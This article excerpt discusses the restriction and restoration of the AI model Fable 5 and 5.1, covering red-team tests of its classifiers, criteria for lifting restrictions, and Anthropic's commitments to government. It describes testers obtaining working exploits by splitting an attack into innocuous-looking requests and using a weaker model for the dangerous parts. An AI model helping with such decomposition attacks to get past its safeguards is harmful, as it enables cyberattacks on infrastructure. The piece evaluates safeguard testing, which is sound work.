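The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got the model to identify known vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, but it never obtained a working exploit. Anthropic says its policy permits this kind of help, which is very close to what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. Within three months of the order, then, Anthropic was openly allowing similar help from a more capable model. That fits the company's claim that the original finding was minor,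 though Anthropic both made the claim and wrote the policy.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's new safeguards more thoroughly than the June repair, judging by its published account of that repair. The classifiers caught every example in a set of harmful requests and blocked fewer defensive tasks than Fable 5's did. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could make 400 calls to the model, see which ones the classifiers blocked, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

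Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested the model for about 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. But in four sessions its testers obtained a working exploit by splitting the task into requests that each looked harmless and getting a weaker model to supply the most dangerous parts. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. Even so, a classifier may allow every part of an attack if it has no information about their purpose.

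### Evidence for lifting a restriction

Officials could lift a restriction because the developer has repaired the weakness, or because closer study shows that the weakness never helped attackers much. To show that a repair works, they would want the following:

- Someone outside the company repeats the original technique on the repaired model and reports the number of attempts and successes.
- Testers who haven't seen the training examples get time to invent new variants.
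- Experts examine whatever still gets through.
- The developer measures false positives on realistic work, including debugging.
- Monitoring is in place, and the developer can tighten the safeguards again quickly.

The public evidence from June doesn't include everything on this list. Anthropic gave a block rate without the number of attempts, and reported CAISI's conclusion without the data behind it. Officials may have seen much more in private. They shouldn't demand far stronger evidence to lift a restriction than they needed to impose it, or a hasty order could keep a harmless model offline for months.

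The evidence should also match the reason for the restriction. A block rate is relevant if officials were worried about a jailbreak. If they were worried that a foreign intelligence service already had access, they would need to know who had been using the model and whether the developer had cut off their access.

### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

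- It will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

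Anthropic's four promises aren't evidence that Fable 5 was safe to restore, because the company could keep them all even if its new classifier didn't work. Early access to safeguards could still produce better evidence before the next release. But Anthropic says it had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and this work didn't prevent the June dispute.

Anthropic also promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Officials would presumably want the company to act just as quickly before an attack began.

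The commitments seem to have influenced officials anyway. When Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on security assessments. A government can reasonably care whether a company will cooperate next time. But if officials treat cooperation as a substitute for test results, they could restore access to a model with a weak repair because they are on good terms with its developer, and keep a soundly repaired model offline because they are not.
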